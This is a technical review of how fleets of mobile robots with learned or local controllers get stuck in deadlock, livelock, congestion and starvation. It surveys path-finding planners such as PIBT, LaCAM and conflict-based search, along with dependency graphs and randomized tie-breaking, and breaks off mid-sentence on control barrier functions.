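# Congestion, Deadlock and Livelock in Fleets of Robots with Learned Controllers

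## How robots sharing a space get stuck

Warehouses, factories and hospitals use fleets of mobile robots that share aisles, crossings and charging points as they carry goods. More and more of these robots choose their own moves. A robot with a learned controller chooses using a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next move. Engineers train the network by trial and error in simulation or by having it imitate the solutions of a conventional planning program.

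A fleet of robots can jam even when every robot works as intended. Veerapaneni (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Motion Planning using Local Policies*, illustrates this with stills from two viral videos, one of Amazon robots shuffling back and forth and one of Waymo cars blocking each other. He suggests that planning only a short way ahead might have contributed.

### Deadlock, livelock, congestion and starvation

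In a *deadlock*, each robot in a set is waiting for another in the set, so none can ever move on. *From Space-Time to Space-Order* (Wu, Veerapaneni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of four robots that fill a two-by-two block of cells, each due to move one cell clockwise. If a robot may enter a cell only after the previous occupant has left it, each robot waits for the one ahead of it, and all four stay where they are.

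The four robots are stuck only because each must wait for the cell ahead to clear before it moves. If they could all start at the same instant and keep exact pace, each would move forward one cell around the ring. Real robots cannot reliably do this. *Offline Time-Independent Multi-Agent Path Planning* (Okumura, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) lists message delay, clock drift and friction among the reasons why each robot starts and finishes its moves at unpredictable times. A robot that sets off before the cell ahead is clear risks hitting one that starts late.

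In 1971, Coffman and colleagues identified four conditions for deadlock in computer systems, which Müller (2025) applies to warehouse robots in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*. A ring of robots, each waiting for the cell ahead, meets all four. A cell admits one robot at a time (mutual exclusion), a robot keeps its cell while it waits for the next (hold and wait), nothing can take the cell away from it (no preemption), and the chain of waiting closes on itself (circular wait). If any one of these conditions is missing, deadlock can't form. Warehouse operators can use this by making narrow aisles one-way, though this leaves fewer routes. They can also put a traffic light on each aisle, or let the jam happen and then back one robot out.

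Whether a deadlock occurs may depend only on timing. Okumura and colleagues give an example of two robots whose planned paths normally work, but who block each other permanently if one takes two steps before the other starts. They prove that deciding whether a given set of paths can lead to a ring of robots, each blocked by the next, is NP-complete, so the computation needed for an exact check can grow very quickly with the size of the fleet. They also describe a simpler blockage, the terminal deadlock, in which a robot parks at its goal and permanently blocks another robot's path. No ring forms in this case, because the parked robot isn't waiting for another robot to move.

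In a *livelock*, the robots keep moving but make no progress. Müller gives the example of two storage machines heading for the same shelf. Each detects the other, both back off, and then both come forward again. Müller uses "livelock" for any endless activity without progress and "oscillation" for activity that repeats. Here "livelock" means only the repeating kind, which leaves out few cases on a finite floor plan. A fleet has a finite number of configurations (the positions of all robots at one moment), so a fleet that never finishes must eventually return to an earlier one. If the goals stay fixed and every policy always gives the same move in the same situation, the fleet then repeats the same loop forever. Memory or randomness in the policy can break the loop, but neither is certain to.

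*Congestion* is milder. The robots still move, but they slow one another down and the fleet delivers less than it could. In simulations with random delays, Wu and colleagues chose slightly longer paths on which fewer robots depended on one another. Compared with a strong planner that ignored those dependencies, this cut robots' waiting time by 16.2% on average and total execution time by 9.1%. Both methods rule out deadlock, so the difference comes entirely from robots delaying one another.

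*Starvation* is probably the hardest of the four to notice. The fleet as a whole makes progress while one robot repeatedly has to give way, for instance where a side aisle meets a busy main one. In a fleet of a hundred, losing one robot's deliveries lowers the total by about 1%, which an operator may well mistake for noise.

### The path-finding problem

Much of the research on these failures uses a simplified model, multi-agent path finding (MAPF), whose standard form Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, set out. The floor is an undirected graph G = (V, E). The vertices V are the places where a robot can stand, such as the cells of a grid, and the edges E join neighbouring places. Each of n robots has a start vertex and a goal vertex. Time runs in equal steps, and in each step a robot either waits or moves along one edge. Write πᵢ(t) for the vertex of robot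 i after t steps. A solution is a set of paths, one per robot, that lead from the starts to the goals without a collision. Most planners based on search exclude two kinds:

- a *vertex collision*, where two robots stand in the same place at the same time: πᵢ(t) = πⱼ(t);
- a *swap collision*, where two neighbours trade places and would have to pass through each other: πᵢ(t+1) = πⱼ(t) and πⱼ(t+1) = πᵢ(t).

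Most of these planners let a robot enter a cell in the same time step that another robot leaves it. Under that rule, the ring of four robots can move because all four step at once. Other branches of the field forbid this kind of following, which leaves the ring deadlocked. Two results on deadlock are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule on following. Under either rule, two robots that meet head-on in a corridor one cell wide are stuck unless one backs out.

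The usual measure of a solution is the *sum of costs*, the total number of steps all the robots need to reach their goals. If three robots arrive after 4, 6 and 9 steps, the sum of costs is 19. The other common measure, the makespan, is the time of the last arrival, here 9. By convention, the steps a robot spends waiting at its goal after arriving for good are not counted. If it has to step aside for another robot and come back, all its steps up to its final return are counted.

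This one-shot version ends when the last robot has arrived. Work in a warehouse continues, so in *lifelong* MAPF each robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) defines a solution as an endless collision-free sequence of configurations and scores it by *throughput*, the average number of tasks completed per step. *FICO* (2025), which presents a planner of the same name, assumes that a robot's next goal becomes known only when it reaches the current one, so no planner can plan every path in advance. According to the survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a one-shot policy can be trained on single episodes that end at the goal, whereas a lifelong policy has to adapt to new tasks indefinitely.

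One-shot tests usually report a *success rate*, the share of test cases in which every robot reaches its goal within a time limit. A case counts as a failure even if only one robot out of a hundred gets stuck. The success rate also doesn't distinguish between a deadlock, a livelock and a fleet that only needed more time.

### Safety and progress

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of property that a program with several simultaneous processes needs. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For robots, a *safety guarantee* is a proof that something bad, such as a collision, will never happen. A *progress guarantee*, the counterpart of liveness, is a proof that a robot will eventually do something good, such as reach its destination.

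A fleet that never moves has no collisions. In the locked ring of four, no two robots share a vertex or trade places, so the ring passes any collision test. This matters in practice because it is easier to add a guarantee against collisions to a learned policy than a guarantee against deadlock. Engineers can put a *shield* between the network and the wheels, a non-learned layer that changes proposed moves so that robots cannot collide. The simplest shield replaces every dangerous move with a wait, and Veerapaneni notes that this can itself cause deadlock. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) describes the same problem in continuous space, where two robots yield to each other or a robot freezes because it rates every forward motion as unsafe. Moves that are all safe when the robots make them can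 still lead to a deadlock later.

Safety and progress also need different proofs. To prove safety, it is enough to show that the fleet starts without a collision and that no step can lead from a collision-free configuration into a collision, as in Lamport's method. A proof of progress needs a quantity that decreases as the fleet gets closer to finishing. Okumura and colleagues use the total number of steps that the robots still have to take along their fixed paths. This number never rises, and if no deadlock is reachable, it falls whenever each robot has had a turn, so it must reach zero. A learned policy does not provide such a quantity by itself, because its robots may move away from their goals to let others pass, and ordinary training does not ensure that the fleet as a whole gets closer to finishing.

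Progress guarantees also differ in strength. A fleet guaranteed not to deadlock can still livelock, and one guaranteed to do neither can still have starvation. Only a proof that every robot arrives (or, in the lifelong version, reaches each goal it receives) rules out all three. Even that proof may not limit how long the robots take, so the fleet can still be badly congested.

### Central planning and decentralized execution

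A *central planner* is a program that tracks every robot and chooses all their moves together. It needs a known floor plan, a start and a goal for each robot, and full communication with the fleet, which automated warehouses can more or less provide. It can detect a ring before it closes. Some central planners are *complete*, meaning they find a solution whenever one exists. Two methods that recur in this field are PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), a fast rule that turns each robot's ranked moves into one collision-free joint move, and LaCAM, a complete search over configurations that uses PIBT to propose the next one.

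Under *decentralized execution*, each robot chooses its own move from what it observes or hears nearby. One reason to do this is to save computing time. On a grid, a robot has five options per step, four directions and waiting, so ten robots have 5¹⁰ or nearly ten million joint moves, and every further robot multiplies the number by five. Good planners avoid trying them all, but computing time is still a constraint. Veerapaneni cites the League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon, which required plans for thousands of robots within one second. A central planner also depends on a steady network and on equipment that tracks every robot in real time. Finally, an unexpected event, such as a robot breaking down in an aisle, can make a long plan out of date, while a robot that picks only its next step from fresh observations can carry on from wherever it is.

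Some of these arguments favour planning only a few steps ahead, which a central planner can also do. Learning is not the only source of the problem. Veerapaneni, who counts both learned policies and short-range planners as "local", writes that nearly all short-range planners can end in deadlock or livelock.

### What "independently learned" can mean

Robots that choose their moves separately may still have been trained together. Most commonly, engineers train one network, called a *shared policy*, on the combined experience of many robots and copy it onto each of them. During training, a second network, the critic, may use data on the whole floor and all the robots' moves to judge how good those moves are. After training, the critic is removed and each robot acts on its own observations. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution, a term that also covers jointly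 training a different network for each robot. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022), a review, says the approach is appealing because sharing one network speeds up learning and roboticists usually have the simulator that joint training requires.

Each robot can also train its own network alongside the others, treating them as part of its surroundings. This gives the robots practice with one another, but Müller points out that each robot's surroundings keep changing as the others learn, which can make training unstable.

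*Separately trained policies* come from different training runs or different makers and meet only in use, as when the delivery robots of two companies arrive at the same lift. Each policy may work well among copies of itself, but no training run has included the mixture.

Most research concerns joint training. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes centralized training with decentralized execution as the most common approach, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant one for cooperating agents. There is less evidence on fleets in daily use, but *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of the transport field, ranks the approach first in both applications and research. An operator who buys a fleet from one maker normally gets the same software on every robot, so the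 shared policy is very likely the norm in deployed fleets with learned controllers too.

### When the failure is collective

An engineer who inspects the four robots in the ring one by one will find nothing to repair. Each robot's sensors correctly detect an occupied cell ahead, and its policy correctly makes it wait. Replacing any of the four with a new robot of the same type changes nothing, and each would reach its goal without delay if tested alone on an empty floor. The failure is collective, meaning that it appears only in the robots' joint behavior.

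Imagining a robot alone on an empty floor also helps to distinguish such jams from a *common-cause failure*, in which many robots fail together because they depend on the same thing. If a server that all the robots depend on goes down, the whole fleet may halt at once, which can look much like a deadlock from above. But a robot alone on the floor would halt too, and better rules for giving way would not prevent the failure. Some cases are mixed. In the two-robot example of Okumura and colleagues, a delay to one robot, which may have an ordinary mechanical cause, sets off the deadlock. Even after that robot recovers, the two remain blocked, and only a change in how they move together can free them.

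## What can be proved when one planner moves every robot

The strongest guarantees against jams come from research on central planners. Each guarantee depends on assumptions about the floor layout, the goal positions or how robots carry out their moves, and ordinary warehouses violate some of these assumptions.

### Finding a solution and finding the best one

A computer can decide in polynomial time whether a MAPF instance has any solution, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis showed this in 1984 for a puzzle in which numbered pebbles sit on an undirected graph and move one at a time into empty neighbouring vertices. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) gives the work as O(|V|³) operations, so doubling the number of vertices multiplies it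 by roughly eight. The result also holds for robots that move simultaneously, because a column of robots driving forward together ends up in the same place as if they had moved one by one, front robot first. The only exception is a full ring of robots that rotates without a gap, and later work extended the result to that case.

Finding the best solution is much harder. Surynek (2010) and Yu and LaValle (2013) proved that it is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly on every instance. The problem remains NP-hard on plain grids. Even guaranteeing a makespan less than a third above the best possible is NP-hard.

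Making aisles one-way to prevent head-on meetings may give the planner a harder problem. The layout becomes a directed graph, and finding any solution on such a graph, even an inefficient one, is NP-complete in general. A polynomial-time procedure does exist for some well-connected layouts.

Another advantage of two-way floors is that robots can undo any joint move by driving it backwards, so a fleet that starts from a solvable configuration can never drive itself into an unsolvable one. A bad move wastes time, but a good enough planner can always recover from it.

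### Conflict-based search

Conflict-based search (CBS) is a widely used method for finding an optimal solution. It first gives each robot its shortest path, ignoring the others, and then looks for a collision. Suppose robots 1 and 2 would both be in cell v at step 5. CBS splits the problem into two branches, one that bars robot 1 from v at step 5 and one that bars robot 2. Each branch needs a new path for only one robot. Every collision-free plan satisfies at least one of the two constraints, so the split excludes no solutions. CBS always continues with the branch that has the lowest objective value, such as total travel time, so the first collision-free plan it finds is optimal. If the instance has no solution, plain CBS can go on adding constraints forever, so it is best to run the polynomial-time solvability check first.

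The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of collisions. In *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints*, Tao, Yu and Hu (2026) timed a version of CBS for robots that have to turn. On a 32-by-32 grid with a fifth of its cells blocked, its average running time rose from 4 milliseconds for ten robots to 32.5 seconds for fifty. Their own planner, which is based on PIBT and does not guarantee optimal plans, took 17 milliseconds for fifty.

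### PIBT step by step

PIBT plans only the next step, carries it out and repeats. Each robot has a priority, which rises by one for every step it spends away from its goal and drops back to a small starting value when it arrives. The starting values all differ, so there are no ties. In each step the robots choose cells in order of priority. A robot ranks its own cell and the neighbouring cells by distance from its goal, and reserves the closest one that no other robot has reserved.

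If another robot is standing in that cell and hasn't chosen yet, it must choose next, using the priority of the robot pushing it (*priority inheritance*). The pushed robot may push others in turn, but it may not swap places with its pusher. If it finds no cell, it stays where it is and its pusher has to try the next-best cell (*backtracking*).

A small example shows both. Take a plus-shaped floor with a centre cell and one cell each to the west, north, east and south. Robot A must go from the west cell to the centre, B from the centre to the east, and C from the east to the south. A has the highest priority, then B, then C.

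1. A reserves the centre. B is standing there, so B inherits A's priority and chooses next.
2. B reserves the east. C is standing there, so C inherits the same priority.
3. C's only neighbouring cell is the centre, which A has reserved, and B has reserved the cell under C. C has to stay, and B's attempt fails.
4. B tries again. It can't stay in the centre, which A has reserved, and it can't go west without swapping with A. The north is free, so B goes there and A gets the centre.

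A has now reached its goal, so its priority drops and B comes first. In the second step B pushes A back to the west and takes the centre, which returns all three robots to where they began. In the third step B tries to enter the east, but C could leave only by swapping places with B, so the attempt fails. B's next-best choice is to stay in the centre, because every other free cell is further from its goal. B keeps its top priority and makes the same choice at every later step, so B and C are deadlocked, with A waiting behind them.

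A three-step solution exists. B moves north while C follows it into the centre. C then moves south while B returns to the centre. Finally, B moves east while A enters the centre. PIBT does not find this solution because B would have to move away from its goal when no other robot is pushing it.

### The progress theorem and its limits

The plus-shaped floor has no loops. Okumura and colleagues prove that PIBT cannot get stuck in this way if every two neighbouring vertices lie together on a simple cycle, a loop of three or more vertices that passes through none of them twice. On such a graph G with n robots, every robot i has some step

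t ≤ diam(G) · n with πᵢ(t) = gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the robot's goal and diam(G) is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two vertices.

The proof follows the robot with the highest priority. Suppose it is at u and requests v, the next cell on its shortest path. Some cycle runs through u and v. If robots fill the whole cycle, each pushes the next, and the last can move into u because the first robot is leaving. The push therefore always succeeds, and the top-priority robot gets one cell closer to its goal in every step. It arrives within diam(G) steps, its priority drops, and another robot that hasn't yet arrived gets the highest priority. After at most n turns, every robot has reached its goal at least once. The other robots may move away from their goals in the meantime, but the proof still holds.

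This guarantees progress, ruling out starvation as well as deadlock, but it limits congestion only loosely. An open grid of 100 by 100 cells has a diameter of 198, so the bound for a hundred robots is 19,800 steps, or five and a half hours at one step per second. Fleets usually take far less time.

PIBT also does not guarantee that all robots will be at their goals at the same time. A robot that has arrived may have to make way for another, and Okumura and colleagues saw livelocks of this kind in their experiments. PIBT is therefore incomplete for the one-shot problem. This matters less in lifelong work, because a robot that arrives gets a new goal. For a version with pickups and deliveries, Okumura and colleagues prove that PIBT completes every task on graphs that meet the same cycle condition, provided that robots with a task have priority over those without one.

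A single dead-end cell, such as a charging bay with one entrance, is enough to violate the condition on cycles. Almost all of the ten benchmark maps in the PIBT experiments violated it. PIBT still solved many instances on those maps, but it was not guaranteed to.

The proof also assumes that a full ring of robots can rotate in one step, which real robots can't do reliably. A variant of PIBT that avoids these rotations has the same time bound if at least one vertex is empty and the graph is biconnected, meaning that it stays connected when any single vertex is removed. Finally, the proof requires the top-priority robot to always request a cell closer to its goal, which isn't guaranteed when PIBT serves as a shield and a neural network ranks the moves.

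### LaCAM and why it is complete

PIBT+ makes up for PIBT's incompleteness by running PIBT for as many steps as the robot with the longest journey needs, then giving the remaining problem to a complete planner. The remaining problem is solvable whenever the original one was, because the robots could drive back to their starting positions.

*LaCAM* (Okumura, 2022) describes a two-level search that uses PIBT to generate configurations. The upper level explores configurations, beginning with the start. For each one, it uses PIBT to generate one next configuration and continues from there, so at first it behaves much like PIBT alone. When PIBT generates a configuration that the search has already visited, the lower level adds constraints. For example, it might require robot 1 to enter cell a in the next step and leave PIBT to place the others. If that produces no new configuration, it tries robot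 1's other options, then combinations of moves for robots 1 and 2, and so on.

LaCAM can be proved complete. At the bottom of the lower level, the constraints fix every robot's move, so PIBT has nothing left to choose. Once the search has used up all the constraints for a configuration, it has generated every collision-free joint move from it. There are finitely many configurations, so the search eventually visits every one the fleet can reach. If the goal configuration is among them, LaCAM finds it, and if not, LaCAM reports that the instance has no solution. The proof does not depend on how good PIBT's proposals are, so any other rule would work if its proposals were collision-free and obeyed the constraints. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses a neural network to rank the moves.

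Ten robots on a hundred cells have up to 10²⁰ configurations, far too many to visit, so in practice LaCAM is fast only when its rule proposes configurations that lead towards the goal. When Okumura replaced PIBT with a simpler greedy rule, the search failed to find a solution within the time limit in most settings, although it was still complete in theory.

On six small puzzles that need careful manoeuvring, PIBT alone solved none, while LaCAM with PIBT solved all six. In a simulated warehouse with aisles two cells wide, LaCAM planned for 10,000 robots within 30 seconds. It had trouble with aisles one cell wide. In a test where pairs of robots had to swap places in narrow corridors, LaCAM needed 128 search steps for one pair, 23,907 for two pairs and 287,440 for three. The search kept visiting configurations that differed in the position of only one or two robots. Completeness guarantees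 an answer eventually, but that may be too late for an operator who needs one within a second.

*Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) shows that a later version, LaCAM*, keeps searching after its first solution and eventually converges to an optimal one. The newest extension, *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (Chang and Harabor, 2026), is designed for jams. It gives blocking robots temporary goals elsewhere on the floor whenever PIBT returns to a configuration already visited. The search tries several such goals before it falls back on the usual constraints. Chang and Harabor prove that the search stays complete whatever rule picks the temporary goals, because the constraints remain available.

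On maze and room maps where robots filled 60–90% of the free cells, the new method solved 89% of 2,625 runs within 30 seconds, compared with 44% for LaCAM*. On the runs that both solved, its first solutions had 15–22% higher solution costs. Random temporary goals worked about as well as goals chosen from the layout of the corridors. But when Chang and Harabor allowed only random goals within eight cells of the blocking robot, the number of runs solved in a smaller test fell from 622 to 491 out of 675. It seems that a robot often has to move far from where it is blocking the others to clear a jam.

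### Guarantees from the map and from reservations

An operator can also design the floor so that simple planning is enough. In a *well-formed* layout, every robot has a path from its start to its goal that crosses no other robot's start or goal. A solution then always exists, because the robots can drive one at a time while the others stay parked. Such a layout also rules out terminal deadlocks behind parked robots. Prioritized planning, a fast method in which robots plan one after another and each avoids the paths already planned, can fail on general maps whatever the order of the robots. In a well-formed layout it can always find a solution, as long as earlier robots avoid the starting places of later ones.

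These guarantees require floor space. One established method for pickups and deliveries needs at least as many parking places away from the work sites as there are robots, along with free routes between all these places. This is hard to arrange on a crowded floor. *Symbolic Planning and Multi-Agent Path Finding in Extremely Dense Environments* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme case, the storage grids at Amazon, where movable shelves occupy most of the cells and the shelf needed for an order may be deeply buried.

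Reservations can also guarantee that robots don't deadlock, by removing one of Coffman's four conditions for deadlock. PIBT removes the no-preemption condition, because a high-priority robot can force a lower-priority one out of its cell if that robot has somewhere to go. In the plus-shaped example, C had nowhere to go, so all four conditions held again.

Dijkstra devised the *banker's algorithm* in the 1960s to prevent circular waiting in computer systems. Each process declares in advance the most it will need. Before granting a request, the algorithm checks whether the processes could still finish in some order, each obtaining everything it declared and then returning it. If they couldn't, the requesting process has to wait, even if the resource is free.

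For robots, the resources are cells, and each robot declares the rest of its route. Suppose three robots are in a two-by-two block, and each must move one cell clockwise and then leave. The robot behind the empty cell can go first, and the other two can follow in turn. If a fourth robot requests the empty cell, the controller refuses, because no robot could go first once the block was full. The method treats each robot as if it might need its whole remaining route at once, so it refuses some harmless moves and makes robots wait longer than necessary. It also assumes that a finished robot gives up every cell the others need, which again requires parking places off the routes.

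### When robots run late

Robots following a correct plan can still deadlock if they don't keep to its timing. For example, a plan might send robot 1 east through a corridor one cell wide between two broad aisles, and robot 2 west through it once robot 1 is out. If robot 1 sets off late and robot 2 leaves on schedule, they meet head-on in the corridor and get stuck.

The robots could all wait for one another after every step, but as *Should I Replan?* (2026) points out, this makes the journey longer. An *action dependency graph*, which Hönig and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the plan's order of moves but not its timing. Each planned move is a node, and arrows link each robot's successive moves. Where two robots use the same cell, another arrow runs from the first robot's move out of the cell to the second robot's move into it. Robots report each move they finish, and a robot may start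 a move only when every move with an arrow pointing to that move is finished. In the corridor, robot 2 has to wait outside until robot 1 has left the cell at the eastern end.

If the arrows form no loop, deadlock is impossible. The number of moves is finite, and some unfinished move always has all its predecessors complete, so at least one robot can continue. The conditions given in *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) are that the plan contains no vertex collisions, swaps or full rings of robots turning at once, and that every delay is finite.

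The condition on rings matters because such a ring produces a loop of arrows. Tao and colleagues' simulator handles rings by releasing all the robots at the same moment, which requires precise timing again. The 2025 architecture avoids the problem by accepting only plans in which no robot enters a cell in the same step that another leaves it.

A robot that breaks down permanently violates the last condition. Every move that depends on it, directly or through other robots, will wait forever unless someone removes the robot or makes a new plan. Shorter delays spread in the same way. If the plan sends a late robot through a crossing first, a punctual one must wait for it even when the crossing is empty. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) reduces this waiting by changing the order during the journey when robots run late, and preserves the guarantee that the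 plan finishes. *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (2024) removes unnecessary waits and keeps at most one arrow from another robot for each move, so the robots also send fewer messages.

### Vehicles that turn, accelerate and brake

The proofs for PIBT assume that a robot leaves its cell in the step after it secures a new one. Many warehouse robots must first turn on the spot, still occupying the old cell. In a ring, a robot may therefore collide with the robot ahead if that robot is still turning. Tao and colleagues let the robots that face the wrong way turn while the rest of the ring waits, and then move them all together. They prove that these joint steps cause no collisions.

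The planner uses two practical rules to keep robots making progress. When two robots need to trade places near a dead end, one rule makes the higher-priority robot back off, as B should have done in the plus-shaped example. The other rule randomly shuffles a robot's ranking after the same robot has pushed it twice. With both rules, the planner solved every test instance, including some with 1,000 robots, which took less than three seconds. Without them, it solved 92% of instances at that size, and far fewer on the grid with scattered obstacles. This is good evidence that the rules work on such maps, but it does not prove that they guarantee progress.

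*From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (Nagai and Okumura, 2026) models vehicles that need several steps to turn, can't start or stop abruptly, and may not enter a cell that another vehicle is just leaving. A moving vehicle can't immediately return to where it was, so the fleet can't rely on undoing its moves as it could on a two-way floor with reversible moves. A few bad moves can leave it with no safe way to continue.

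Ordinary PIBT handles this poorly, solving 76% of test cases with five vehicles and none with twenty. Nagai and Okumura therefore made it plan six steps ahead and include a safe way to brake, and it then solved every case at those sizes. Combined with LaCAM, the new version handled several hundred vehicles within a few seconds on most maps, whereas classical LaCAM handles thousands. It often failed in a warehouse with aisles one cell wide, as the original LaCAM had.

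They also tried letting vehicles follow one another directly. They expected this to help, since it gives the planner more options, but the success rate fell. They conjecture that the ban on following keeps vehicles from bunching into tight queues that none of them can back out of.

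## Why robots following the same local rule can block each other

When two robots meet, a central planner can decide which one goes first. If the robots choose their own moves, one has to go and the other has to wait, but robots running the same policy tend to make the same choice.

### Two robots with the same view

Suppose two robots with the same policy meet head-on in a corridor one cell wide, with a passing place some way behind each of them. Each robot observes another robot directly ahead, free cells behind and a goal further along the corridor. If the policy is deterministic, so that the same observation always produces the same move, both robots make the same move. They both try to move forward and the shield holds them in place, or they both wait, or they both back up. Their positions still mirror each other afterwards, so they again have the same view and choose the same move.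 As long as they move in step, neither robot yields while the other advances.

Computer scientists met this obstacle in leader election, where connected processors must choose exactly one leader among themselves. Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors without names cannot always do this with a deterministic program. Itai and Rodeh retell her argument for a ring of four in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Opposite processors are always in the same state, so if one becomes leader, the other does too. Aspnes gives the general proof, by induction over rounds, in the lecture notes *Leader election*. If two processors and their neighbours match in one round, the two receive matching messages and so match in the next.

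Some layouts have no such symmetry. In Aspnes's example, processors in a line agree on which way is left, so each can identify itself by its distance from the left end. A compass can similarly help tell robots apart. If the network's input is a map with north at the top, the eastbound and westbound robots in the corridor receive different inputs, so a single network can learn to let eastbound robots through first. The symmetry argument applies fully only to policies that observe everything relative to the robot itself.

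Robots following the same rule block each other only where their identical moves conflict. In an aisle two cells wide, two robots that both keep right pass each other without either yielding.

### What breaks the tie

The simplest remedy is to give each robot a distinct name. In one classic algorithm, each processor on a ring sends its own number clockwise and forwards only numbers larger than its own. The processor that receives its own number back becomes the leader. Robots could compare serial numbers in the same way, but the robot with the lowest number would lose every encounter and might never reach its goal. Raising a robot's priority while it waits, as PIBT does, avoids this.

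Memory and communication do not break an exact tie by themselves. Two robots with the same history remember the same things and send each other the same messages. Both help when the robots already differ in a way they can't observe directly, such as when one has waited longer or has further to go. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains one policy for a whole team, together with the messages its robots exchange. The robots may differ only in their current state, size and goal, so the messages can help break a tie only if the robots differ in at least one of these. In simulation, the policy avoided collisions nearly as well as the expert it learned from, even when some messages got lost.

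Small differences in timing can also break the symmetry. *Deterministic Leader Election* (2020) studies identical radio transmitters that run the same deterministic program, where only differences in wake-up time can break it. Real robots never start at exactly the same instant, so perfect ties are rare on an open floor. Ties are probably more common with grid-based policies. These observe only which cells are occupied, so two robots a few centimetres out of line can still have identical observations.

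### Leaving it to chance

The remaining option is a policy that chooses at random. Take two robots on opposite sides of a doorway one cell deep. In each step, each robot independently advances with probability p and otherwise waits. If both advance, the shield stops both. The tie breaks when exactly one advances, and the chance of this is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The average number of steps until the tie breaks is one divided by this chance.

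| p | Chance per step | Average steps | Still tied after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5.6 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50.5 | 82% |

The tie breaks fastest when each robot advances with probability p = 1/2. As p rises above 1/2, the robots stay stuck longer, although a strong preference for one move is usually a sign of successful training. Engineers often switch off the randomness after training and have each robot take the move that the network rates highest. In the doorway, that sets p to 0 or 1, so both robots always make the same choice and the tie never breaks.

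If each of n robots around one free cell independently advances with probability p, the chance that exactly one advances is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This chance is highest at p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. It is then 50% for two robots, 42% for four and 39% for ten, and it falls towards 1/e (about 37%) as n grows. At the best p, even a large crowd therefore needs fewer than three attempts on average. But if ten robots use p = 0.5, which is best for two, exactly one advances in only 1% of steps, and they need about a hundred attempts on average.

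Itai and Rodeh use the same idea to elect a leader. Each processor volunteers with probability 1/n, where n is the number of processors competing. If several volunteer, only those compete in the next round. For large rings this takes 2.44 rounds on average. Each processor has to know n, but a robot that can see only its nearest neighbours may not know how many others are competing.

Randomness also can't guarantee a result by any fixed deadline. Aspnes points out that if it could, writing a fixed list of coin tosses into the program would give a deterministic solution, which Angluin ruled out.

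### Dithering

Breaking the tie once is not enough if the robots can later reverse the decision. Suppose the two robots in the corridor meet head-on, each with a passing place k cells behind it. At every step, each robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to push forward or yield. If one pushes and the other yields, both move one cell in the direction of the push. If they make the same choice, neither moves. The pair therefore shifts in half of the steps on average, each time in a random direction, and often undoes its previous shift. On average, one robot reaches its passing place after k² shifts, or 2k² steps, which is 50 steps for k = 5.

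If the robots instead keep their roles once their coins differ, they need only six steps on average: two to break the tie and make the first shift, and four for the rest. To keep their roles, the robots need a policy with either a memory or an observation that reveals the roles, such as the other robot's direction of motion.

Deterministic policies can dither too. A velocity obstacle, introduced by Fiorini and Shiller in 1998, is the set of velocities that would make a robot hit another one if the other kept its present course. Each robot chooses a velocity outside this set. When two robots approach each other, both swerve. Their original courses are then clear, so both return to them, which puts them back on a collision course. *Reciprocal velocity obstacles*, introduced ten years later, prevent this by having each robot make only half of the correction, on the assumption that the other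 will make the rest.

### Meeting too late

So far, the robots have detected each other in time. Now suppose the corridor is 30 cells long and each robot sees only five cells ahead. Two robots enter from opposite ends at the same time. Each sees an empty corridor, so entering is sensible. When they come into view of each other, both are twelve cells inside. A priority rule can still decide which one must leave, but that robot has to reverse all the way out, and if another robot has followed it in, that one must reverse first. If they meet in the middle and dither as described above, with k = 15, they need 450 steps on average, compared with 16 if they keep their roles.

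A better tie-breaking rule at the entrance would not help, because neither robot can detect the tie at that point. The robots need to sense farther ahead, communicate with each other or get information from an outside source about whether the corridor is free. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) cites a 2007 result by Duhaut and colleagues that deadlock is unavoidable if robots share no information about the overall situation.

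Learned controllers often combine a local policy with a route that a separate program plans for each robot alone. According to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, this can make blocking worse, because routes planned independently may send several robots into the same corridor. In their system, robots follow the learned policy until one of three signs suggests a jam: a robot and a neighbour have both slowed down and the neighbour is making no progress; a robot has taken too long to reach the next point on its route; or two robots are each other's most urgent collision risk and a collision or near miss is imminent.

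The system then cuts out a small grid around the robots involved and solves a MAPF problem for them alone. It converts the solution into closely spaced points, which the robots follow using the same learned policy. A central planner therefore briefly directs the stuck robots, using a view of the whole jam that no single robot has. Wang and colleagues report that this method raised task completion from marginal to near-universal.

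### When the collision filter stops everyone

On an open floor, two robots that meet head-on could simply steer around each other. A shield can make them stop all the same.

A common shield for continuous motion uses a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive while the robots are safe and zero at the limit. Grover and colleagues analyse the version h = D² − Dₛ², where D is the distance between two robots and Dₛ the smallest distance allowed. The filter requires that

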